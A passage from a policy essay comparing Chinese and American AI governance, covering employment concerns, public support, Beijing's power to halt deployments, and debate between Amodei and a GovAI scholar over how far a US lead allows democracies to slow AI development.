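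Rapid deployment could also cause the unrest the party wants to prevent. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that faster adoption brings many of the risks sooner. Students' fields could change completely by the time they graduate, and large numbers of unemployed graduates would threaten social stability.

Chinese policy specialists have become much more worried about AI's effect on jobs. In early 2024, Matt Sheehan asked a small group of them to rank seven risks from AI, and jobs came sixth. A similar group ranked jobs second in early 2026 (Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). These were closer to focus groups than to representative surveys, but the government's policies have changed in the same direction. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 called for assessments of AI's effect on employment, according to Lawfare. An official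 had earlier suggested limits on automation in certain jobs.

The second supposed advantage is that AI companies in China meet little organised opposition. In a KPMG survey cited in the Lowy Institute's *The AI "enthusiasm" gap is a dangerous misnomer*, 69% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. A government with public support and no opposition party or independent unions can introduce AI with fewer delays.

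Some of that support is probably genuine, since many people in China have seen technology improve their lives. But the Lowy article points out that the authorities have silenced and arrested critics of digital technology, so people hear fewer arguments against it and may hesitate to repeat the ones they do hear. Protests and lawsuits can also show developers and officials that a product harms people before it spreads across the country. Without them, a government may deploy AI faster but discover serious mistakes later.

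Clear rules might also help companies. Mint suggests that firms that know the political limits are less likely to build a business around something Beijing later prohibits. That is plausible for chatbots, whose developers have detailed tests to work from. But it did not help the founders of Manus, who sold their company to Meta and then had to undo the sale.

The ability to order companies to slow down would be valuable if advanced AI became dangerous. Chinese regulators can delay a public chatbot by withholding approval, and the NDRC's treatment of Manus shows how forcefully the state can intervene in a private company. An American president who wanted to stop a training run would probably face lawsuits and resistance in Congress.

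So far, Beijing has used this power cautiously and mainly for other purposes. The State Council called for prudence over jobs in October 2026, but in guidelines that Sinification describes as still strongly in favour of spreading AI. In the same guidelines, it told universities to expand AI courses "at an exceptional pace".

Leaders also need to know about a danger before they can order anyone to stop. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight releases. Based on Beijing's handling of COVID-19, Schaefer expects it to stop the releases without telling other countries what had happened. This could be quick and effective inside China but leave developers elsewhere to repeat the mistake.

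### How far democracies can slow down

Beliefs about China's advantages affect safety policy in the United States. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that any slowdown within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slowed by more than this lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible.

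How long American companies could stop or slow down before Chinese ones caught up depends on the size of their lead. If the lead were three months and Chinese companies kept their previous pace, American companies could stop for three months or continue at half speed for six. Epoch AI estimates the lead in cybersecurity at six to seven months, which would let them continue at half speed for about a year.

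However, if Chinese companies make some of their progress by learning from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Suppose American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies consequently fell to three-quarters of their previous speed. A three-month American lead would then last a year, instead of the six months it would last if Chinese companies didn't slow down. Amodei's limit is therefore looser the more Chinese companies depend on American models.

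Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody in Washington can say how large a lead would be enough. The people Qian asked seemed to want it as large as possible, which would make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against slowing down. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful abilities.

Famous researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they leave out researchers who never left China, who make up more than half of those credited on DeepSeek's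 major papers.

Americans also worry that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China generates less per person. The per-person figure is not very relevant, because a data centre needs spare power at its own site. Qian argues more convincingly that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory.

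Qian replies that raw data is hard to turn into the specialised material that post-training needs, and that China's industry for producing such material is far less developed than America's. China could still have a data advantage in narrower fields such as facial recognition or medicine.

Qian's argument weakens the claim that China would suddenly speed ahead if American companies slowed down. It does less to answer Amodei. His limit would apply even if China had no special advantage, because a rival a few months behind can catch up at its ordinary pace.
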